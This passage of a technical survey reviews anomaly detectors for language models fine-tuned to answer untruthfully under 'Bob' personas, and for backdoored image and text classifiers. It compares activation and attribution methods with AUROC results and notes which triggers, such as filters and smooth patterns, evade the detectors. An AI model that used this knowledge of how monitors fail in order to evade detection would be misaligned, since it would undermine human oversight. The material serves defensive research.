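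In the addition dataset, the model judges whether statements such as "12 + 14 = 27" are true. Alice rejects this one because the sum is 26, and Bob rejects it because he takes the sum to be 36. No number can be correct for both, so in all five arithmetic datasets they agree only when both answer "False".

The first anomaly detector for these models, which used the outputs of probes at every layer, had an average AUROC of about 0.95. It was weakest on capitals, SciQ and authors, where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

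Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Alice's easy questions. When the model answered hard questions as Bob, the probes in the middle layers still predicted mostly correct answers. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behavior. So a model answering as Bob still represents the right answer, at least in part. EleutherAI suggested that the model might compute both answers and choose one at the end. If it does, the activations might look similar in both modes, but replacing an activation would affect the output differently in each, so attributions should work especially well.

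### Hiding the names

To keep detectors from just recognizing a name, the trusted questions use four of the sixteen Alice-like names, and the test questions use the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. When Johnston and colleagues scored Mistral's activations by Mahalanobis distance, the results were no better than with the original two names on any dataset except modular addition, and were often much worse. The older detector based on probe outputs also did significantly worse, which was unexpected because a good probe for the model's answer should ignore who is answering.

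A subtler version of the shortcut may remain. During fine-tuning, the model has to learn which names go with which kind of answer. If its activations record this, they can reveal a Bob-like name even when the name has no effect on the computation. Modular addition on Mistral may be an example. Johnston and colleagues list it as a task on which the model did not learn to answer in two ways, yet detectors using activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 with the local outlier factor and 1.000 with the Mahalanobis distance. Detectors using attributions reached 0.885 and 0.815. One would expect lower scores from features that measure influence on the answer, although 0.885 is still surprisingly high for a model whose behavior barely differed.

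### Scoring one question at a time

EleutherAI fitted a separate detector to each layer and combined the scores. The table gives the average AUROC over datasets from the 2025 paper, for all test questions and for those on which Alice and Bob agree. Attributions are the estimated effects of replacing each attention head's activation with its mean, and probe shift uses the same replacement.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral, all | Mistral, same answer | Llama, all | Llama, same answer |
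|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.730 | 0.747 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.639 | 0.682 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.652 | 0.696 |

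On Mistral, attributions and probe shift average slightly higher than activations under the local outlier factor because the averages cover different datasets. Those for attributions and probe shift include the squaring dataset, on which they scored 0.966 and 0.976, but the average for activations does not. On the nine datasets that all three share, activations average 0.846, attributions 0.837 and probe shift 0.838.

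The result for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations is uncertain. The paper reports 0.816, the lowest Mistral figure in the table, but EleutherAI's first report gives 0.871, higher than the score of any other online detector in either source. The first report's results on nine datasets do average 0.871, with 1.000 on five, 0.988 on hemisphere, and between 0.568 and 0.687 on NLI, SciQ and sentiment. The paper's breakdown lists only single-layer results for this detector, so 0.816 probably doesn't combine all the layers, and 0.871 seems the better figure to compare with the others. In the first report, attributions scored by Mahalanobis distance average 0.790 on the same datasets, and probe shift averages 0.835.

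Other results also changed between the two sources. Attributions scored by Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.666 on hemisphere in the first report and 0.814 in the paper. The averages have no error bars, but a gap of 0.01 between two kinds of features means very little.

The scoring rule often mattered more than the features. EleutherAI also computed attributions along ten principal components per head instead of for a single replacement by the mean. Detectors using these attributions averaged 0.852 with the local outlier factor, among the best results on Mistral, and 0.661 with the Mahalanobis distance, among the worst.

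EleutherAI also tested whether detection from activations improves when the detector uses fewer dimensions. Keeping only the top principal components lowered the Mahalanobis average from 0.871 to 0.796. Results improved on NLI (0.568 to 0.673) and sentiment (0.687 to 0.760) but got much worse on hemisphere (0.988 to 0.754). A different choice of directions might still do better, because the directions in which trusted activations vary most are not necessarily those in which Bob differs from Alice.

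Probe shift depends little on the choice of layer, and it also did best when detectors used one layer at a time. Single-layer detectors with the local outlier factor averaged 0.786 on probe shift, 0.758 on attributions and 0.749 on activations across the layers of Mistral and the nine shared datasets. But a probe-shift detector at layer 28 uses the heads of all earlier layers, so it has far more information than an activation detector at the same layer.

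### The Llama averages

On Llama, activations give the best results under both rules, but three of the ten datasets (hemisphere, SciQ and NLI) have nothing to detect because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on them. Johnston and colleagues meant to exclude such cases, but the published averages match the means over all ten.

Without those three datasets, the order under the local outlier factor changes, with probe shift averaging 0.848, activations 0.843 and attributions 0.829. Probe shift's small lead comes entirely from sentiment, since activations did better on average on the five arithmetic datasets and on population. With the Mahalanobis distance, activations still lead attributions, averaging 0.857 on the seven remaining datasets compared with 0.703.

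### When Alice and Bob agree

The questions on which Alice and Bob agree most closely resemble the problem of the diamond in the vault. On these questions, a detector can't succeed by noticing an unusual answer, because the model should give the same answer to normal and anomalous inputs. Averages over all the datasets were close on Mistral, but results for individual datasets were not. The table shows the results for each dataset on this subset, taken from EleutherAI's first report.

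| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis | Activations, local outlier factor | Attributions, local outlier factor | Probe shift, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.887 | 0.923 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.872 | 0.942 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.934 |
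| Population | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.895 |
| NLI | 0.565 | 0.525 | 0.930 | 0.887 |
| Sentiment | 0.721 | 0.725 | 0.534 | 0.495 |
| SciQ | 0.519 | 0.520 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Average | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.842 |

With the local outlier factor, probe shift and activations are tied, and attributions are slightly behind. The paper's 0.860 for probe shift again includes squaring. With the Mahalanobis distance, activations have the best average and are nearly perfect on six datasets. They could not do this well if an unusual reason for an ordinary answer were visible only in local computation. For Bob's faulty rules, the activations usually show a difference, though it may reflect the name instead of the rule.

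Attributions also depend more on the answer itself than activations do. Excluding SciQ, their AUROC under the local outlier factor differed by 0.07 on average between questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they disagree, compared with 0.03 for activations. On population, for example, attributions scored 0.970 when the answers differed and 0.859 when they were the same, while activations scored 0.997 and 0.980. This makes sense because an attribution estimates an effect on the model's preference for one answer over the other. A test on all questions can therefore overstate how well attributions detect when the model answers for a different reason.

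### Unbalanced answers

In two datasets, splitting the questions by difficulty unintentionally split them almost entirely by answer too. In SciQ, the correct answer is "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In Population, difficulty depends on the size of the city, and the question is whether the city has more than 30,000 people, so Alice's answer is "yes" to every easy question and "no" to every hard one.

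A detector that learned what is normal from "true" answers may treat a normal "false" as anomalous. When Alice and Bob disagree on a hard SciQ question, Alice's answer is almost always "false", and Bob's is "true", which matches the trusted set. Bob should therefore, and does, look more normal than Alice. On these questions, Mistral's AUROC under the local outlier factor was 0.296 for activations, 0.381 for attributions and 0.340 for probe shift. On questions where Alice and Bob agreed, all three were close to chance.

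But the imbalance doesn't fully explain the failure on SciQ. Population has the same imbalance, yet activation detectors on Mistral still separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly there. A stronger signal can evidently outweigh the change in answers.

Removing SciQ would raise all the averages without changing the ranking much. The larger problem is that a deployed model will also receive questions whose answers are distributed differently from those in the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues kept the unbalanced datasets for this reason, although the shift in them is more extreme than they intended.

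### Scoring a whole batch

For offline detection on Mistral, EleutherAI scored several kinds of features with quantum entropy, which looks for directions of excess variance in the batch.

| Features | All questions | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.936 | 0.926 |
| Probe shift, mean replacement, all layers joined | 0.864 | 0.886 |
| Attributions, ten principal components | 0.840 | 0.837 |
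| Attributions, mean replacement, all layers joined | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| Gradient norms | 0.688 | 0.713 |

Activations clearly performed best here, whichever datasets are averaged. On the nine datasets common to all the methods, activations scored 0.936, the best version of probe shift 0.849 and the best version of attributions 0.831. Activation detectors were essentially perfect on six datasets and reached 0.975 on sentiment, where online detection had performed poorly.

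Batches probably help activations so much because Bob follows a single rule in each dataset, so his questions tend to move the activations in the same direction. Batches also helped attributions, but unevenly. With ten principal components per head, the attributions' average rose from 0.661 with the online Mahalanobis distance to 0.840 with quantum entropy. With mean replacement and all layers joined, it rose only from 0.755 to 0.791.

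Access to a batch does not by itself ensure good detection. Johnston and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian distribution to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, then scored each question by how much better the second fit its activations. This method averaged only 0.828. Refining the two Gaussians step by step to make each describe one group lowered the average to 0.778.

The sources differ on what the batch contained. The first report and the paper describe it as the unlabeled test questions, while EleutherAI's second report describes it as easy questions from both Alice and Bob. The second setup would be a harder test, because the detector would have to apply what it learned about Bob from easy questions to hard ones.

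On Llama, activations with quantum entropy averaged 0.791 over all ten datasets and 0.904 over the seven where the model had learned to answer in two ways. EleutherAI did not report offline results for attributions on this model. Keenan and colleagues later reported that functional attribution, which perturbs the weights, separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but they scored a whole batch and did not make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. Activations with quantum entropy also reached 1.000 on addition, with the harder test questions.

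### NLI and sentiment

NLI on Mistral is the best evidence that attributions can reveal something activation detectors miss. The local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 on attributions but 0.513, about chance, on activations. The gap was almost as large on questions with the same answer. Quantum entropy raised the AUROC on activations to 0.814, but attributions computed with ten principal components reached 0.960.

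The activations must also contain the relevant information, but a standard score didn't separate it from all the other ways they vary from question to question. Something similar happened in the two-activation max network.

Sentiment on Llama is a weaker case. With the local outlier factor, probe shift scored 0.741, attributions 0.659 and activations 0.488, but quantum entropy on activations beat all three at 0.789. Attributions also lost their advantage when scored by Mahalanobis distance, falling to 0.322.

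Neither success was repeated on the other model. Sentiment gave the opposite result on Mistral, where activations scored 0.658, attributions 0.432 and probe shift 0.409. NLI can't be checked on Llama because that model never learned Bob's rule. An operator couldn't know in advance which tasks call for attributions.

Johnston and colleagues also tested whether different detectors do well on the same tasks. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, 0.99 with that of a detector based on sparse autoencoders, and only 0.60 with that of the local outlier factor on attributions. In a number of cases, attributions did modestly better than chance when activations did not, and the reverse was much less common.

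These correlations compare success rates over tasks and layers, not the scores of individual questions. Two detectors could have a correlation of 0.99 and still miss different questions within each dataset. The two detectors with the lower correlation also differed in both features and rule, because the attribution detector used the local outlier factor and the activation detector used the Mahalanobis distance. But changing only the rule on activations left the correlation at 0.97, so most of the drop must come from the features.

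### Combining activations and attributions

EleutherAI tried two ways of combining the two kinds of features on Mistral, using the Mahalanobis distance. Neither improved on the average of 0.871 for activations alone, though combining them should help if the two kinds fail on different tasks.

A detector using activations and attributions joined into one vector scored 0.850. On NLI it scored 0.468, while attributions alone scored 0.908. A layer has 4,096 activations and only 32 attributions, so the activations probably outweighed the attributions.

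Averaging the activation and attribution scores gave 0.843. This combination kept the success of attributions on NLI (0.909) but fell to 0.851 on hemisphere and 0.435 on sentiment, where activations alone had reached 0.988 and 0.687. The attribution scores seem to have had more influence on the average, perhaps because they varied over a wider range. Averaging activation scores with probe-shift scores gave 0.854.

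Choosing the better detector for each dataset (attributions for NLI and activations for the other eight) would have raised the average to 0.909. But that choice requires labels that a detector doesn't have. Putting both sets of scores on a common scale before averaging them might recover some of the benefit by keeping one set from dominating, though EleutherAI's results don't show whether it would.

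In a summary of the project, EleutherAI concluded that none of its methods based on attribution patching consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

### The distance between class centers

The success of activation detectors depends largely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob are. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be these averages at one layer, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all test activations at that layer. Johnston and colleagues define the separation as

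$$S = \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the centers divided by the total variance.

Suppose the activations vary in 100 independent directions, with a variance of 1 in each. If $S = 0.1$, the centers are about 3.2 standard deviations apart, and the two groups hardly overlap along the line joining the centers. If $S = 0.01$, the centers are one standard deviation apart, and the groups overlap heavily.

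These values were rough thresholds in practice. No Mahalanobis detector on activations did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was SciQ. EleutherAI describes the relationship between separation and detector performance as S-shaped. It lists three cases where detectors did fairly well despite a low separation, all using single layers of Mistral on population, subtraction or addition.

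Computing the separation requires labeled examples from Bob, so an operator can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The separation between Alice and Bob in the output logits explained between 9% and 18% of the variation in separation inside the model, depending on the comparison method. The total variance of the logits, which requires no labels, explained 21%. So a model can give quite different answers for the two characters while its activations for them stay close together.

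### Why Llama was harder

Johnston and colleagues found that detectors did about as well on Llama as on Mistral on the arithmetic datasets, but worse on Llama on the other five. On those five, no detector averaged above 0.8 on Llama, and many did no better than chance. The gap is clearest on Population, where the top online score was 0.987 on Mistral and 0.581 on Llama.

Part of the explanation is that Llama learned Bob's behavior less thoroughly. EleutherAI measured this with a "quirkiness coefficient". For each character, they subtracted the model's loss on that character's answers from its loss on the other character's answers. The coefficient is the smaller of the two differences. Suppose that with Alice-like names the loss is 0.2 on Alice's answers and 1.5 on Bob's, a difference of 1.3, and that with Bob-like names it is 0.9 on Bob's answers and 0.7 on Alice's, a difference of −0.2.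 The coefficient is then −0.2, which means the model still favors Alice's answers when it should answer as Bob.

Llama's coefficient was negative on hemisphere, SciQ and NLI, and positive but lower than Mistral's on the other non-arithmetic datasets. Llama was less confident in its answers and leaned toward the truth even under Bob-like names. Longer training would probably not have helped, since EleutherAI had already trained each model until its loss on held-out questions began to rise.

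Weak learning only partly explains poor detection. Llama learned Bob's rule on population and sentiment, but detection was still poor on both. Detection was excellent for modular addition on Mistral, even though the model's behavior had barely changed. The coefficient tracked detection fairly well on Llama but less well on Mistral.

Llama's activations for the two characters were also closer together, which fits the results on class centers but leaves the cause unexplained. Llama is the more capable model and had a lower loss on most of the datasets. Johnston and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained on more text are generally harder to monitor this way. If they are, that would reverse an earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that anomaly detection was easier in larger models. This comparison can't show whether they are, because it covers only two models, which differ in many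 ways.

EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these detectors would not reliably catch. It then made the work a lower priority until someone had a substantially new idea.

### Sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows

Before stopping, EleutherAI tried two other ways of describing Llama's activations, hoping that a better description would make anomalies easier to find. Both used layers 23 and 29 and were trained on the original model, before fine-tuning.

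The simplest score based on a sparse autoencoder counts the features that are active on a test question but were never active on any trusted question. It averaged 0.737. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent averaged 0.729, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.741.

A normalizing flow is a trained, reversible function that transforms activations so that they follow a simple known distribution. An unusual vector should then have a low probability under that distribution. Using this probability as the anomaly score gave an average of only 0.581, probably because fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had moved even the normal activations away from the distribution. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the transformed activations gave an average of 0.737. Both this average and the results for single datasets were very close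 to those for untransformed activations. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising, since the flow should have changed the shape of the data considerably.

Both methods re-describe the activations without measuring how the output depends on them. Their near-identical results suggest that the activation detectors on Llama had reached a limit that re-description alone would not overcome. On sentiment, probe shift scored 0.741, compared with 0.454 for the sparse autoencoder count, so other features can sometimes exceed that limit.

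EleutherAI also tried two methods meant to detect signs of error instead of departures from a trusted set. For the first, EleutherAI trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral, with good results on population (0.912) and hemisphere (0.842) but chance or worse on arithmetic. The second measured how much the model's answer shifted after a prompt suggested that one answer was "no", and it averaged 0.506.

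### Adversarial images

EleutherAI applied the same detectors to adversarial images in a small exploratory test. It used a standard classifier and a robust one trained to resist adversarial alterations, and scored all features by Mahalanobis distance.

On the standard classifier, activations had an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. Results for attributions along the top principal components varied greatly between layers. On the robust classifier, activations did no better than chance, while attributions did slightly better than chance at most layers.

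In the last result, attributions again revealed a signal that activations missed, but the effect was tiny and comes from a single model. There may also be less of an anomaly to find in a robust classifier. Fooling one usually requires a more visible change, which can make the image look more like the wrong class, so the classifier may mislabel it for fairly normal reasons. EleutherAI did not test attackers who try to fool both the detector and the classifier.

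## Backdoored image classifiers: attribution maps against activation patterns

Attribution methods should work better on backdoors than on foreign images or Bob's faulty rules, because a few pixels often cause the abnormal answer. If a small sticker makes a network read every stop sign as a speed limit sign, the sticker must outweigh the rest of the picture. A map of how much each pixel contributed to the output should then be bright at the sticker and dim elsewhere.

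A trigger is easier to see in an attribution map when it covers fewer pixels. Suppose a trigger supplies 90% of the winning logit for a 32-by-32-pixel image. If the trigger is a 3-by-3 patch, each of its pixels contributes 10% of the logit, about 1,000 times as much as a typical pixel outside it. If it is a color filter over the whole image, each of the 1,024 pixels contributes roughly 0.1%, and none of them stands out.

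Most of the relevant experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used small classifiers, so they are better evidence about the two approaches than about current detectors. One applied the same scoring rule to both activations and attributions.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. A network labels an ordinary 0 as "0" because it detects the features of a 0, but it labels a triggered 9 as "0" because it detects the features of a 9 together with the trigger. They expected this difference to appear in the activations.

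Activation clustering searches an unchecked training set for poisoned examples. It trains the network on the whole set and records the last hidden layer's activations for every example. For each class label, it then reduces the activations of the examples with that label to 10 dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. Because k-means returns two clusters even for clean data, another step has to decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable option was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and use the retrained network to classify that cluster. It mostly gives clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from.

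On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs or movie reviews. It also reached 99.9% when Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, so it worked even on a class with natural variety.

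These results are weaker evidence that the method can distinguish between different reasons for the same output. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because poisoned images still resemble their original class, which the network has to keep apart from the target class. In their plots, the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lie close to ordinary images of the same digits. The method may therefore find a 9 among images labeled 0 without detecting the trigger. A triggered image that already belongs to the target class would be a closer match to the diamond in the vault, because its label is correct whether or not the trigger causes it.

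The method also works offline, on a batch in which 10% to 33% of a class is poisoned, so the poisoned examples form a large cluster for k-means to find.

### How MISA finds a trigger

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, used attributions to judge one image at a time. The defender has the network and a small set of clean images but has never seen the trigger. They define the attribution of feature $i$ by integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x^b$ to the actual input $x$:

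$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^b)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F^y\big(x^b + \alpha(x - x^b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F^y$ is the network's output for the predicted class $y$. The implementation uses DeepSHAP, which also compares an input with a baseline. The baseline is a black image for three datasets and a set of ordinary images for the fourth.

The choice of baseline can determine whether integrated gradients reveal an unusual mechanism. In the max network from earlier, $a_2$ determines the output at (2.9, 3.0), while $a_1$ determines it at every trusted point. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the integrated gradients at (2.9, 3.0) are (0, 3), and those at the trusted points are (3, 0) or (5, 0). With the trusted mean (4, 1.8) as the baseline, $a_1$ is the larger activation along 96% of the line, so the integrated gradients are (−1.05, 0.05), almost the same as the (−1, 0) at the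 trusted point (3, 0.8). Averaging over the line hides the switch from $a_1$ to $a_2$, which the gradient at the input would show.

MISA's detection procedure has three steps:

1. A one-class support vector machine (SVM), fitted to the attribution maps of clean images, draws a boundary around them and flags any new map that falls outside.
2. For a flagged image, MISA takes every feature whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the image's average. These features are the candidate trigger.
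3. MISA copies the candidate into 100 clean images that the network does not already assign to the suspicious label. If at least half of them switch to that label, it reports a trigger.

It starts with the pixels and repeats the procedure at later layers until one of them raises an alarm.

Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA on 409 backdoored networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs (CIFAR-10) or German traffic signs. The triggers included patches of various shapes, scattered pixels, noise, Instagram filters and faint patterns that vary smoothly across the image. Some networks responded to a single fixed trigger, others to a set of patches in different positions. For fixed triggers, MISA caught 97% of the images containing them and falsely flagged 15.5% of clean images. For varying triggers, it caught 98.7% and falsely flagged 13.8%. Its overall AUROC was 0.96.

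The comparison method was STRIP, which blends the input with clean images and flags it if the predicted label hardly changes. At its default threshold, STRIP caught about 59% of images with fixed triggers and raised false alarms on about 1% of clean ones. MISA raises far more false alarms at its own default, which makes the two default detection rates hard to compare, but STRIP also detected less than MISA at other thresholds. STRIP was much faster, taking 1.32 times as long as an ordinary prediction, while MISA took about 91 times as long.

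### The same SVM on activations

Kiourti and colleagues also fitted the SVM directly to the last activation layer to see whether attributions were necessary. The table gives the percentages of triggered and clean images that the SVM flagged before the copying test.

| Dataset | Activations, triggered | Activations, clean | Attributions, triggered | Attributions, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 70.0 | 70.1 | 99.0 | 70.5 |
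| Clothing | 67.4 | 85.0 | 99.0 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.4 | 98.4 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Traffic signs | 75.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 70.6 |

This comparison changes only the features, and attributions outperform activations on every dataset. The false alarm rate of about 70% is deliberate. Kiourti and colleagues set the SVM's ν parameter, which limits the share of clean training examples outside the boundary, to 0.7 because the copying test later removes most false alarms.

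The activation results seem to come from a badly fitted SVM, though. With ν at 0.7, the SVM should flag about 70% of clean images, but it flagged all of them on traffic signs. The likely cause is the formula for the similarity of two vectors, $\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$. With γ at 0.2, two vectors at a distance of 5 have a similarity of only 0.007. If activations are usually farther apart than that, new images will have almost no similarity to the stored ones. Kiourti and colleagues give one value of γ and do not describe tuning it separately for activations.

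The SVM also pools all classes, whereas activation clustering and Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector treat each class separately. The SVM may therefore miss a triggered stop sign whose activations are normal for some class but abnormal for the label it received. This makes the table weak evidence that activations lack the information needed to detect triggered inputs.

MISA's success depends more on the copying test than on the SVM. On CIFAR-10, the SVM flagged every image, clean or triggered, when it used pixel attributions, but the full procedure caught 96.9% of triggered images with no false alarms. On 23 traffic-sign networks, removing the SVM raised the detection rate from 97.8% to 99.4% and the false alarm rate from 12.7% to 19.1%. MISA uses the attribution map mainly to choose which features to copy. The copying test then checks directly whether those features cause the label,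 which neither activations nor attributions can show on their own.

### Patches and spread-out triggers

The results by trigger type fit the calculation with the patch and the filter. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that MISA caught.

| Trigger | Pixel attributions | Intermediate-layer attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | 93.6 | 99.4 |
| 8-by-8 patch | 74.3 | 94.0 |
| Patch at the center of the image | 68.1 | 89.1 |
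| 9 to 16 scattered pixels | 67.8 | 97.6 |
| Noise | 85.4 | 89.3 |
| Instagram filter | 0.3 | 94.0 |
| Smooth pattern | 0.0 | 98.8 |

Pixel maps work well for small patches away from the main object but fail completely for filters and smooth patterns. Using intermediate layers recovers nearly all of the lost performance, presumably because a filter that covers the whole image can still strongly activate a few units inside the network.

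However, the false alarm rate on networks without a backdoor rose from 2.8% with pixels to 14.7% with intermediate layers. A plausible reason is that, at a later layer, the strongest features of an ordinary traffic sign may be enough to make other images look like that sign, so these features would pass the copying test even though nothing is wrong. Detection also depends heavily on which layer is used. Across the same 23 traffic-sign networks, attributions at layer 12 caught 98.9% of triggered images, while those at layer 20 caught 0.2%.

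The improvement at intermediate layers may come partly from the activations themselves, since unusually high activations also affect attributions. Copying the most unusual activations at the same layers, without using gradients, would test this, but Kiourti and colleagues did not try it.

### Unusual features and unusual mappings

*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that checks separately for unusual activations and for unusual computation from activations to output. It splits the network into early layers that extract features and later layers that turn the features into a label. The first check applies the local outlier factor to the features, separately for each class. The second compares the network's label with that of a new classifier trained on the features of clean images. The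 detector flags an image if its features are unusual or the two labels differ.

The second check tests whether these features would normally lead to this label, though it takes no derivatives and so doesn't strictly measure local computation. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that each check missed, along with results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector.

| Images and trigger | Feature check | Mapping check | Both together | Mahalanobis |
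|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixel pattern | 100 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Digits, background pattern | 34.4 | 17.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, white box | 99.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | failed |
| Traffic signs, moving square | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | failed |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 98.1 | 80.8 | 78.9 | failed |
| CIFAR-10, box with circle | 0.1 | 94.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, triangle with square | 0.2 | 94.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
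| Faces, sunglasses | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 17.7 |
| Faces, lipstick | 94.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 7.8 |

Each check catches triggers that the other misses almost entirely. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier was trained only on clean images, yet it gave about 94% of triggered images the same label as the backdoored network did. The features of those images must already have resembled those of the target class, so the last step, from features to label, was not abnormal. For faces with sunglasses, the features appeared normal, but the new classifier assigned them a different label than the backdoored network did.

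The activations do contain signs of the sunglasses. The feature check reduces each feature vector to three measures of its overall size, and its false alarm rate is below 0.5%. The Mahalanobis detector uses much more of the activations and caught 82% of the faces with sunglasses, 92% of those with lipstick and 92% of the digits with the pixel pattern. Its false alarm rate was 8% to 14%, compared with 3% to 12% for the mapping check. On these datasets, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well as the two checks together, though Fu and colleagues report that it failed on traffic signs.

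The photo filter was again the hardest trigger, and both checks missed most of the filtered images. Fu and colleagues then added random noise to the clean images before fitting the checks. This lowered the share of filtered images that got past the detector with the attacker's label from 69.6% to 7.8%, without reducing accuracy on clean images. The features therefore contained signs of the filter that the original checks had missed.

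### Judging a whole network

Attributions can also reveal a backdoor before anyone has seen a triggered image. In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) use clean images to compute a gradient heatmap for every class the network can output, not just the predicted one. They expect the heatmap for the attacker's target class to highlight a small, compact region that stays the same across images. The method combines measures of these three properties into a score and flags any class whose score is an outlier, with an anomaly index above 2.

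On traffic signs with trigger patches from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels, NeuronInspect's index for the target class was 3.0 to 4.0, compared with 1.3 for a clean network. Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that changes the network's labels, found none of the 14-by-14 triggers and took about ten times as long as NeuronInspect. A faint pattern over the whole image was harder to detect. In a test on a single network, NeuronInspect's index was 2.24, not far above the 1.77 for a clean digit classifier.

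In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) look for the trigger in the last hidden layer. For each class, they rank the units by how much they would contribute to that class on clean images of other classes. They then set the top units to high values, a few at a time. In a backdoored network, accuracy drops sharply after a few units, because raising them has an effect like the trigger's. A separate network, trained on hundreds of networks labeled as clean or backdoored, uses these accuracy curves to classify the network being tested.

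When only a linear layer follows these units, the ranking depends only on weights and activations, as in Gradient Short-Circuit. The AUROC was 0.95 on simple digit classifiers and 0.89 on traffic-sign networks with polygon triggers, but 0.75 on a more varied set that included filter triggers. Within that set, it was 0.83 for polygons and 0.65 for filters. The method also needs a backdoor that affects many classes. Its AUROC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class but 0.55, barely above chance, when it worked on only one.

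### Errors in the attribution maps

A detector that relies on an attribution map inherits the map's errors. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) measures these errors with backdoors, since the experimenter knows which pixels contain the trigger. Its benchmark, BackX, replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the map is right, the attack stops working. BackX also measures how much of the trigger the map covers.

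Among nine attribution methods, those that compute a gradient or integrated gradient for each pixel generally did better than Grad-CAM and its relatives, which enlarge a coarse map from a late layer. Kiourti and colleagues had seen the same weakness in one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, where MISA caught every triggered image but a version that used Grad-CAM and no SVM caught 70.7%.

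Yang and colleagues also found that plain gradients located triggers better when the sign was ignored, and that both plain and integrated gradients located them better when computed from logits instead of probabilities. An attribution detector may therefore perform poorly because of small choices in how its maps are computed.

Greater visibility did not make triggers easier to locate, and BackX's results on invisible triggers were good. These triggers came from a network that generates a different faint pattern for each image. The good results do not necessarily contradict MISA's failure on smooth patterns, because MISA has to copy enough of the pattern to make the trigger work in another image, while BackX only has to disable the trigger. Replacing part of a fragile pattern may be enough to do that. On ImageNet, the triggers were so fragile that replacing randomly chosen pixels easily disabled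 them, so Yang and colleagues left that dataset out of this test.

BackX also starts from images that contain a trigger. Attribution maps of clean images have bright regions too, so a method that locates known triggers well may still raise many false alarms.

### Text triggers and recent detectors

In text, an inserted word can serve as a trigger, much as a patch does in an image. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, treat the words with the highest attributions as possible triggers. Their method, AttDef, reached an average accuracy of 79.97% in what they call pre-training defense but only 48.34% in post-training defense. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that a text trigger can also be a sentence structure or a writing style. Like image filters, these triggers are spread across the input rather than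 contained in one part of it, and AttDef's tests covered only inserted words and sentences.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines gradients with attention weights, which determine how much a language model uses each word when processing the others. The method scores every word while the model runs, so it can locate the suspected trigger as well as flag an anomaly. Attention weights are computed in the ordinary forward pass, so the method mixes the two approaches.

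Some newer image detectors use no gradients. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) find two signs of a trigger in vision transformers. In some attacks, the attention heads focus on the same part of the image to an unusual degree. In others, some heads concentrate their attention much more than the rest. Their detector needs no training data, model outputs or knowledge of the trigger.

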